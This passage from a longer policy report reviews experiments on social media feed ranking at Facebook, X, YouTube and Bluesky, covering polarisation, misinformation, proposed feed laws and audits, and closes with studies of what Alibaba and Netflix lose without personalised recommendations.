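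A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes cannot account for the whole difference. The ranked feed contained 2.6 percent untrustworthy content and the chronological feed about 4.4 percent. If the changes had cut the first figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, normal ranking would have produced 3.4 percent, and the chronological feed would still have contained 28 percent more than that. But the changes could have been in effect for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Allowing for that, the chronological feed would have contained about 46 percent more than normal ranking. Both estimates assume that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed and that the two teams' definitions of untrustworthy content are comparable, although Bagchi's team rated news outlets and Guess's counted posts from anyone with at least two reports against them.

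The effect on the polarisation findings is harder to estimate. If Meta had calmed the ranked feed, the two groups' experiences may have been more similar than in a normal year, and the experiment may have understated the effect of switching off the usual ranking. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, discussed the issue in *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to the Wall Street Journal's summary of the editorial, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions.

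Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat warns against applying their numbers to another year, but it doesn't address the complaint that the control condition changed partway through. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who led the project's study of political news links, reject a different criticism, that research of this kind gave companies control over the coding of variables.

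Repeating the experiment under normal ranking would settle much of this, but according to the campaign group Free Press, Meta said it did not plan to allow similar research in 2024. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major ranking changes, because platforms can alter a feed under study without telling anyone, even though researchers now register their plans in advance. They also conclude that ranking can reduce misinformation when a company wants it to. Letting users turn off personalisation need not sacrifice that benefit, because a platform can demote an unreliable source without any information about the user.

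### What a law changes and a trial does not

Nyhan and colleagues listed several limitations of their study. Participants had used Facebook for years before the experiment, the treatment lasted three months, and the study covered a single country during a bitter election. The researchers reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. Increasing it might polarise people even if reducing it does not make them more moderate.

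Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, consider such limits fundamental barriers to drawing conclusions about society. They argue, among other things, that withdrawing something does not reverse its effects. Long-time users of the language app Duolingo who stopped for a week would remain about as fluent, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone whom Facebook had polarised over ten years might stay polarised after three months of a calmer feed.

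Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effects between newer and longer-standing Facebook users, which counts somewhat against this argument. But even the newer users were adults who had formed their political views before the experiment began. The argument is stronger for laws about minors, because an experiment that withdraws personalised feeds from adults cannot estimate the effect of a rule that keeps a thirteen-year-old from ever getting one.

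The other main difficulty is that people on a network affect one another. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found in a ranked feed and shared. Publishers and politicians kept writing for the ranked feeds of everyone outside the experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and others, who measured a 23 percent rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. Politicians might write differently if a law changed which posts the feed promotes for everyone, but they have no reason to do so during an experiment on a small share of users.

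The problem can be put in symbols. Suppose that changing a person's own feed changes some outcome, such as their dislike of the other party, by $d$. Changing everyone else's feed changes it by a further $s$. If an experiment covers a share $q$ of all users, and the second effect grows in proportion to that share, the difference between the treated and control groups is

$$(d + qs) - qs = d$$

The experiment measures only $d$, however many people take part, because the control group lives in the same society and so also experiences the second effect, $s$. A law that applied to everyone would produce $d + s$. As an invented example, let $d$ be −0.01 standard deviations. If $s$ is −0.10, the law reduces dislike by 0.11. If $s$ is +0.05, perhaps because publishers respond to chronological feeds by posting more often and more angrily, the law increases dislike by 0.04. The experiment would measure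 −0.01 in both cases.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the example of a power grid to show that the second effect may not grow in proportion to the number of people treated. If there is a surge at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates, but a surge at enough of them blacks out the whole network, including the substations in the control group. Comparing treated and control substations would show little difference in either case.

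How much this matters depends on the law. Under an opt-out rule that few people use, nearly everyone else keeps the ranked feed, much as in the experiments. The 2020 results are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to a person who switches, although people who choose to switch may differ from those assigned at random. The results are a much weaker guide to a law that changes the default for a whole country. California's AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds for under-16s, lies between the two. A fifteen-year-old's classmates would also lose their personalised feeds, but creators with mostly adult audiences would have little reason to change what they make.

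These arguments show that the 2020 experiments cannot rule out large effects of a law, but they are not evidence that such effects exist. Any such effects could also be harmful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to studies that use the uneven spread of internet access or social media to estimate effects on whole populations. Those studies more often find harm, including more polarisation and more hate crime. But they depend on assumptions, for example that fast internet did not arrive first in places that were already changing politically. They also estimate the effect of social media as a whole, so they provide little evidence about whether a different ranking would be better.

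### Does seeing the other side help?

Reducing like-minded content mostly gave people more posts from sources in between. Two earlier experiments added opposing views directly.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group of them $11 to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. The participants did not know in advance what the account would post.

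Republicans invited to follow the liberal account became more conservative. On a seven-point scale of policy opinions, they moved 0.12 points to the right of those who were not invited. Democrats moved very slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant.

The estimated effect on Republicans who answered every question about the account's tweets correctly was much larger, at 0.60 points. This estimate may be too high, because the method attributes the whole difference between the groups to these people, who were only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group. If the tweets also influenced the other 128 who followed the account, the effect on the 53 was smaller than 0.60 points.

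For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) encouraged Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets, some of which opposed their politics. This changed the political slant of the news sites they visited. People who saw news from the opposing side became less hostile to the other party, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

The two experiments, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite as an example of conflicting results, conflict less than they seem to because their main findings concern different outcomes.

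| | Bail and colleagues | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter | Facebook |
| Source of opposing views | Mostly politicians, opinion leaders and organisations | News outlets |
| How people came to see them | Payment to follow an unknown account | Encouragement to subscribe; reading was optional |
| Length | One month | Two months |
| Opinions on policy | Republicans moved right | No detectable change |
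| Feelings about the other party | Not the main outcome | Less hostile |

A person can keep the same opinion on immigration but feel less dislike for people who disagree. The experiments' findings differ directly only on policy opinions, where Bail and colleagues found a shift among Republicans and Levy found none.

The most likely reason for that difference is the source of the messages, which *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also highlights. A news report from an opposing outlet may explain why the other side thinks as it does, whereas a tweet from an opposing politician is often an attack on the reader's own side. Bail and colleagues note that political elites are more polarised than ordinary voters and that dislike of them could have strengthened the reaction, but they could not identify the mechanism. Choice may also matter. Levy told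 the American Economic Association that he had only nudged people and had not forced anyone to read anything, whereas people in Bail's experiment earned money by paying attention to messages they had not chosen.

When a law requires diverse feeds, the type of content may therefore matter more than the amount. A platform could meet a quota for opposing views with posts from the angriest politicians, since those would probably have the highest predicted engagement. The German proposal to favour publishers that meet journalistic standards is closer to what Levy tested, although users would not have subscribed to those publishers.

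Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from outlets they had subscribed to if those outlets opposed their views. A liberal who subscribed to Fox News, for example, saw fewer Fox posts than a liberal who subscribed to MSNBC saw MSNBC posts. Levy concluded that such algorithms may increase polarisation by limiting exposure to opposing news. The chronological experiment does not support this for feeds as a whole, since turning off the ranking slightly reduced cross-cutting content. But Levy looked at outlets that people had subscribed to, while Guess and colleagues counted everything from friends, pages and groups. A chronological feed may well show more opposing news to the few people who follow opposing outlets without changing the average.

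### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

On Facebook in 2020, much of the feed came from accounts and groups that people had chosen. Recommendations matter more on video platforms, where critics have warned of filter bubbles, which supply more videos with the same slant, and "rabbit holes", which supply increasingly extreme ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both on a copy of YouTube that they had built. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, which ran between 2021 and 2024.

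In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. The balanced version recommended two videos from each side, while the slanted version recommended three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from either side.

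The recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos chosen by liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. The researchers found only two significant shifts in attitude, both in the third experiment and towards conservative views on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives moved by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

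The fourth experiment removed the choice and showed people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. There was no detectable difference in opinions between people whose videos became progressively more extreme and people whose videos stayed at the same level. Moderates did respond to which side the videos took, so the videos could evidently persuade people a little.

The average viewing session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments cannot detect what years of watching might do. The recommendations came from YouTube's public data and were not based on anyone's viewing history. The treatment was also mild, because the slanted version replaced only one video in four. Liu and colleagues do not rule out slow effects, or strong effects on a small number of susceptible people. A law that protected those people could still be worthwhile, even though the benefit would not show up in an average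 across thousands of ordinary viewers.

They also cite a study in which Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news over a longer period. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change. This resembles Levy's finding on opinions and suggests that changing people's viewing habits is easier than changing their attitudes.

Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough people for such long sessions, even through commercial survey companies. If the effects are smaller than their experiments could detect, they doubt that researchers will ever detect them under controlled conditions. Platforms have plenty of potential participants, but outside researchers can run experiments on them only if a company gives them access or they find a way to change feeds without its help.

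## The experiments on X

Outside researchers have experimented on X without the company's help. Some paid people to use one of the app's two existing feeds, which tests the choice most feed laws address. Others asked people to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear on screen, to test rankings that no platform offers.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", a feed ranked by algorithm, and "Following", a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users that July through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent said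 they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

"For you" was the default, and about three-quarters of participants started on it. Random assignment therefore created four groups.

| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to the algorithmic feed | Assigned to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (3,759 people) | No change | Algorithm switched off |
| Chronological (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched on | No change |

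The researchers compared people who switched feeds only with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect.

| Outcome, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | 95% confidence interval | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
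| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |

None of the changes in the last column was statistically significant. If the researchers had ignored users' starting feed, the two results on policy priorities would have averaged about half a percentage point, and the researchers would probably have reported no effect.

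The confidence intervals for switching on are wide, and some begin close to zero. The evidence is firmer when the researchers combine all the questions about policies and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

Three times as many people started with the algorithmic feed as without it, so a lack of participants does not explain why switching it off had no detectable effect. Switching off changed the index by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, the change would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval.

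Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, which agrees with the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts.

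| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal ones, but its largest effect was to cut posts from news organisations by more than half. For example, a user who switched it on would see fewer news reports about the war in Ukraine and more activists' opinions about it.

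The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners, so the change of ownership may not be the cause.

### The accounts that stay

Among participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, those who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed. The researchers argue that this explains the asymmetry, because people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced them to and still see those accounts' posts after it is switched off.

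Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. She then discovers five activists through the algorithmic feed, who each post ten times a day, and follows them. If she switches back to the chronological feed, she no longer sees posts from accounts she doesn't follow, but half of the 100 posts in her feed each day come from the activists.

To test this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds that participants saw or would have seen at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed by 9 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). This difference did not exist before the experiment. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and perhaps 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

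The experiment also never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. Participants reported their opinions while they were still supposed to be using the assigned feed. The lasting effect is therefore inferred from the accounts people followed and from the lack of change among long-standing users of the algorithm.

There are other possible explanations. People whom the algorithm persuaded about Ukraine may stay persuaded, whatever later appears in their feeds. The two starting groups also differed, since the chronological users had chosen to switch away from the default feed. They were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

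### Existing users and new users

These results suggest that an off switch will do little to change political opinions within a couple of months among people who have used the algorithmic feed for years. The switch is still useful because it more than doubled the share of posts from news organisations and gives users control over how the platform uses their personal data.

If the effect lasts because people still follow accounts that the personalised feed recommended, switching the feed off would work better with a tool for reviewing those accounts. A platform could list the accounts that a user first saw as recommendations and offer to unfollow them all at once. This would make less difference if the effect lasts because people's opinions persist. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the tool to a random half of the people who switch the feed off.

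Letting people turn off the algorithm at sign-up could keep it from shaping the list of accounts they follow. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it did not study new users. Its chronological users already followed accounts, and many may have used the algorithmic feed before. If the app suggests accounts during registration, its recommendations can shape even a new user's strictly chronological feed. Australia's planned prompt would reach both new and existing users, so its effects on the two groups could differ.

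The asymmetry also makes it more important that a user's choice of feed lasts. Before the Dutch ruling, Facebook and Instagram returned users from the chronological to the personalised feed, the same switch that changed opinions on X. A user who noticed after seven weeks and switched back might still follow some of the accounts they had added in the meantime.

The size and direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might have moved people in opposite directions and left the average unchanged. The study covered people who used X at least several times a month, and the effect is probably smaller for occasional users. The study shows that an experiment that switches ranking off could have missed a change in opinions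 caused by Facebook's ranking before 2020, but it doesn't show that such a change happened.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes almost everything about what a person sees. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's exposure to only one kind of post and left the rest of the personalised feed as it was. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

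A browser extension sent each participant's "For you" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

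Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Moving the hostile posts down the feed cut that number to one or two, while adding more raised it by about four. The researchers then asked how warmly people felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
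|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 points | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Unlike Gauthier's participants, these people responded to changes in both directions, and the researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. They compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in US polarisation. But they took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. The changes also affected anger and sadness while people were reading, but not in the final survey.

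The preprint reports no statistically significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss that a company would care about. When hostile posts moved down the feed, people liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent. These differences could be due to chance.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team to demote posts rather than remove them. Users could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but exposure to them fell by 91 percent, so their authors might see little difference between demotion and removal. A law requiring this ranking would also have to define hostility, whereas a chronological feed requires no judgment about any post.

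### Asking people what they want to see

Letting users judge can avoid the need for an official definition. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the top ten from a chronological feed for each of 806 American users in February 2023. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

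Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Its political tweets made readers feel worse about those opponents. Overall, participants wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranking therefore served people worst on politics, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that it kept them on the platform longer.

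Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. For example, a liberal who wants to read attacks on conservatives but not on liberals would get a less hostile feed, but the remaining attacks would all be on conservatives.

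When a person wanted several tweets equally, the researchers avoided much of this problem by ranking the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the person's own side.

The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates could produce a different result. The study also measured immediate reactions to individual tweets, not whether months of a different feed would change anyone's attitudes. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which used surveys and feed-building exercises with young American adults, similarly concludes that stated preferences could complement engagement signals and make users more satisfied.

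Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want in their feeds and what they see. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the ones X's algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats, and in a second study the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values.

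People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. X's ranking can give a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, according to code published in 2023. Arguing with a post may therefore lead the algorithm to show someone more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues present this as a likely explanation that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

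### Trials of alternative rankings

Stray and colleagues tested five rankings in a trial that ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers also reported results for each one. "Bridging" here means favouring posts likely to improve relations across a political divide.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
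|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
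| Added news | Inserted reports from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. With about 1,400 people per ranking, the differences between rankings may be due to chance, so the table is poor evidence that a law should choose one over another. Overall, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

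The rankings made participants' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse. Adding news had the largest negative effect, though it was also among the most effective ways to reduce polarisation. It did not make people measurably better informed. The researchers suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read and that posts from unfamiliar sources may have displaced ones that people valued.

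*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the 2020 Meta experiments probably found no such effect because they tested different rankings. The team's own extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used the apps on their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there. Changing the feeds on phones too could therefore have a larger effect.

William Brady's Bluesky experiment, published in May 2026, found that the engagement feed made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. It also led them to underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts, according to Northwestern University. The researchers' alternative feed made this perception more accurate. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

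Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* stresses that this alternative feed made no top-down decision about content. That is true of ranking constant posters lower, which only requires counting their posts. But the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, which requires deciding which posts are toxic. A law could require only the lower ranking for constant posters, although the experiment did not test that change on its own.

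The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a much smaller test. Researchers asked 1,000 people about six topics before and after showing them feeds ranked at random, by engagement, by approval from their own political side, or by a bridging method. Each feed contained only three posts, so the test measured the effect of a few minutes of reading rather than months of ordinary use.

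### A rule about what the ranking optimises

These trials suggest that a rule about what the ranking optimises for could reduce political hostility more than a rule against personalisation. Neither Gauthier's experiment nor the 2020 one on Facebook and Instagram found that switching the algorithm off reduced affective polarisation. Two experiments that kept feeds personalised but changed which posts they favoured did reduce it slightly. However, *Consensus or conflict?* concludes that research on redesigned recommenders in general shows changes in what people see more clearly than reductions in polarisation.

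An objective rule would also apply to the default feed, so it would reach people who never open their settings. It would not give users the privacy or control that a right to refuse profiling does, but the two rules could coexist.

The most direct version would limit the weights in the ranking formula. Suppose X's model predicts that, among 1,000 users like the football fan in the earlier example, a friend's photo will get 50 likes and 1 reply, and a political insult will get 10 likes and 10 replies. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the photo scores 77 and the insult scores 280, so the insult ranks higher.

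| Weight of a reply | Score of the photo | Score of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 50 + 27 = 77 | 10 + 270 = 280 |
| 1 | 50 + 1 = 51 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A law that barred platforms from counting a reply for more than a like would reverse the ranking without anyone having to classify the insult. But the platform could restore the old result by adding a new signal, such as the time people spend reading the replies. Friends also use replies to talk to each other, so the rule would push down some of the conversations users value most. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would take a related approach for minors by restricting the signals a recommender system may use.

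A broader rule would set a goal and let the platform choose the formula. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) proposes "long-term user value" as the goal in its policy brief for the EU, meaning outcomes that match people's considered hopes and preferences for the future. The institute gives no fixed formula, but it adds in its American brief that platforms would need data other than engagement, such as user surveys, to learn what those hopes and preferences are.

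Jonathan Stray partly defends ranking by engagement in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*. It helps keep users over the long term, and people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. A rule that banned engagement signals altogether would discard that information. Milli's results point to a narrower problem, since participants were fairly content with the engagement feed except on politics.

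Long-term user value can also conflict with reducing polarisation. Someone may sincerely want a one-sided feed, and in Stray's trial the news content that reduced polarisation made people's experience worse. A legislature would have to decide which goal matters more. If it chose to reduce polarisation, American courts might treat the law as a restriction on content, which would be harder to defend than California's limits on the use of minors' data.

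### How a regulator could check

Reading X's published code would not be enough to explain how its feed works. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines in X's 2025 release. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back towards its source. In 13 places they could go no further because X had not published the model, service, list or setting involved. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

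X's published code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a factor that defaults to 0.75. X can override that value when the system runs, so outsiders can't tell how large the factor is in practice. The code also shows that X requests labels for posts from Grok, its language model, and uses them in the ranking, but it doesn't show how Grok assigns them. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X uses.

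Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems, and approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Act doesn't mention source code but doesn't exclude it from those requests either. An inspector who obtained the weights could check compliance with a rule about replies and likes. If the rule instead set a goal such as long-term user value, the weights would show what the platform was trying to predict, but not whether users were better off.

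The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) proposes that platforms continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. In a holdout experiment, a randomly chosen group of users does not receive the changes that everyone else gets. If a platform altered its ranking to increase viewing time, the regulator could see whether the holdout group was more or less satisfied than other users a year later.

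Platforms have enough users to detect small effects. At the usual standards, comparing the final survey answers of two equal groups to detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations requires about

$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 17{,}400 \text{ people per group}$$

That is more people than Stray and colleagues had in their whole trial, although a platform would need fewer if it used people's earlier answers, as that trial did. If only one person in 20 answered the survey, a platform would have to invite about 700,000 people. That is about 1.5 percent of the users of the smallest platform covered by Article 38, which would have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

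The regulator would have to set the survey questions in advance, or the platform could publish whichever measure made its ranking look best. The regulator would also have to check that the holdout group kept the old ranking, given that Meta changed the comparison feed during the 2020 experiment. Even in a well-run holdout, both groups would read posts written for the ranking that most people use, which is the main weakness of individual-level trials. A platform could capture more of a new ranking's effect on what people write by introducing it in some regions before others, but it would need many regions to separate the ranking's influence from local events.

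## What shopping and streaming services lose without personalisation

Online shops and streaming services record what people buy and watch, so they can measure what they lose when they remove personalisation. These losses matter for regulation because the EU's Article 38 and China's off switch cover large online marketplaces as well as social networks. The records also help show whether people choose more widely once a system stops using their personal data.

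### Alibaba's home page without personal data

The largest measured loss comes from a field experiment with 555,800 customers that Tianshu Sun and colleagues ran with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and published in 2023 as *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. According to a 2023 summary of the same title from USC Marshall, Sun's business school at the time, the control group saw recommendations based on their demographics and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the treatment group, Alibaba chose the home page's recommendations using only data about products and sellers.

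Customers clicked on recommended products 75.3 percent less often. CKGSB (2024), the business school that Sun later joined, also gives results for different sellers.

| Change without personal data | All sellers | Small and medium sellers | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | −33.6% | −54% | −27% |
| Value of sales | −81.1% | −90% | −79% |

The home page had become something close to a bestseller list. It recommended about 280,000 different products instead of 4 million, and 1,000 products from leading brands filled 90 percent of the slots.

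According to USC Marshall's summary, the change did not significantly affect large, well-known merchants, but this seems inconsistent with the 79 percent fall in their sales. They probably lost heavily, but less than small sellers did. If the two groups in the table cover all sellers, the figures imply that small and medium sellers' share of sales fell from about 19 percent to about 10 percent. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, people new to the site and people in smaller cities and towns.

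It is unclear whether the 81 percent covers all of a customer's purchases or only those that started on the home page. Suppose a customer makes a fifth of her purchases from home-page recommendations and the rest through search. An 81 percent fall in that fifth would cut her total purchases by 16 percent, or by less if she used search to buy some of the products the home page no longer showed her.

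A 2010 test on Google News had a similar result, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026). Better recommendations raised the click rate on recommended stories by 30 percent but did not raise the site's overall click rate, apparently because they drew clicks away from other sections.

Alibaba's replacement ranking may also have been worse than it needed to be. A shop that isn't allowed to profile its customers can still recommend phone cases to someone looking at a phone, or rotate the products on its home page so that the same 1,000 don't fill it every day.

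### Separating recommendation from taste at Netflix

Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, and many of them would have found the same films anyway. Counting how often people watch what the service recommends would therefore exaggerate the effect of recommending it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate that effect from viewers' existing tastes, using five weeks of viewing data from about 2 million American users in early 2025.

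In their model, a user watches one title or nothing each day, and each title's appeal has three parts:

$$\text{appeal} = \text{match with the user's taste} + \text{bonus if recommended} + \text{chance}$$

The model infers taste from what the user has already watched. A recommendation boosts viewing by an amount that varies by title and depends on how prominently the home page displays it. The researchers could estimate this boost because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results. If 6 in 100 users with similar histories watch a film when the home page shows it and 2 in 100 watch it when the page doesn't, the recommendation accounts for 4 of the 6.

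They checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated well with what they did watch (0.86).

The researchers then simulated three other recommender systems. Matrix factorisation, the kind of personalised system that Netflix used about ten years ago, predicts a user's taste from patterns in what many users have watched. Engagement here means the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration and rises when a few titles take more of the viewing.

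| Replacement system | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

An HHI that is 42.5 percent higher is equivalent to viewing being spread evenly over about 70 titles instead of 100. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every title gets equal viewing to almost 1 when a single title gets all of it, hardly changed. It covers the whole catalogue of about 7,000 titles, most of which presumably have small audiences under any system.

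Popularity ranking would therefore narrow the range of titles Netflix's audience watches as a whole. But the older personalised system, matrix factorisation, would narrow it almost as much, so personalisation alone does not protect less popular titles. The version tested was basic, and a well-tuned one might do better. Random recommendations barely widened viewing, probably because people still looked for what they liked.

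Most of the benefit came from matching titles to the right people. The paper's averages imply that if 1 in 1,000 typical users would watch a title without a recommendation, about 3 in 1,000 would watch it if it were recommended to everyone. Among the users Netflix actually recommends it to, about 30 in 1,000 watch, which is 29 more than among typical users without a recommendation. About 15 of those 29 watch because these users were already more interested in the title, 2 because of the ordinary effect of a recommendation, and 12 because these users respond to the recommendation more strongly than typical users would.

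On Netflix, moderately popular titles gained most from this matching. The biggest hits need little help, and the researchers suggest that the smallest titles may be too obscure to target well.

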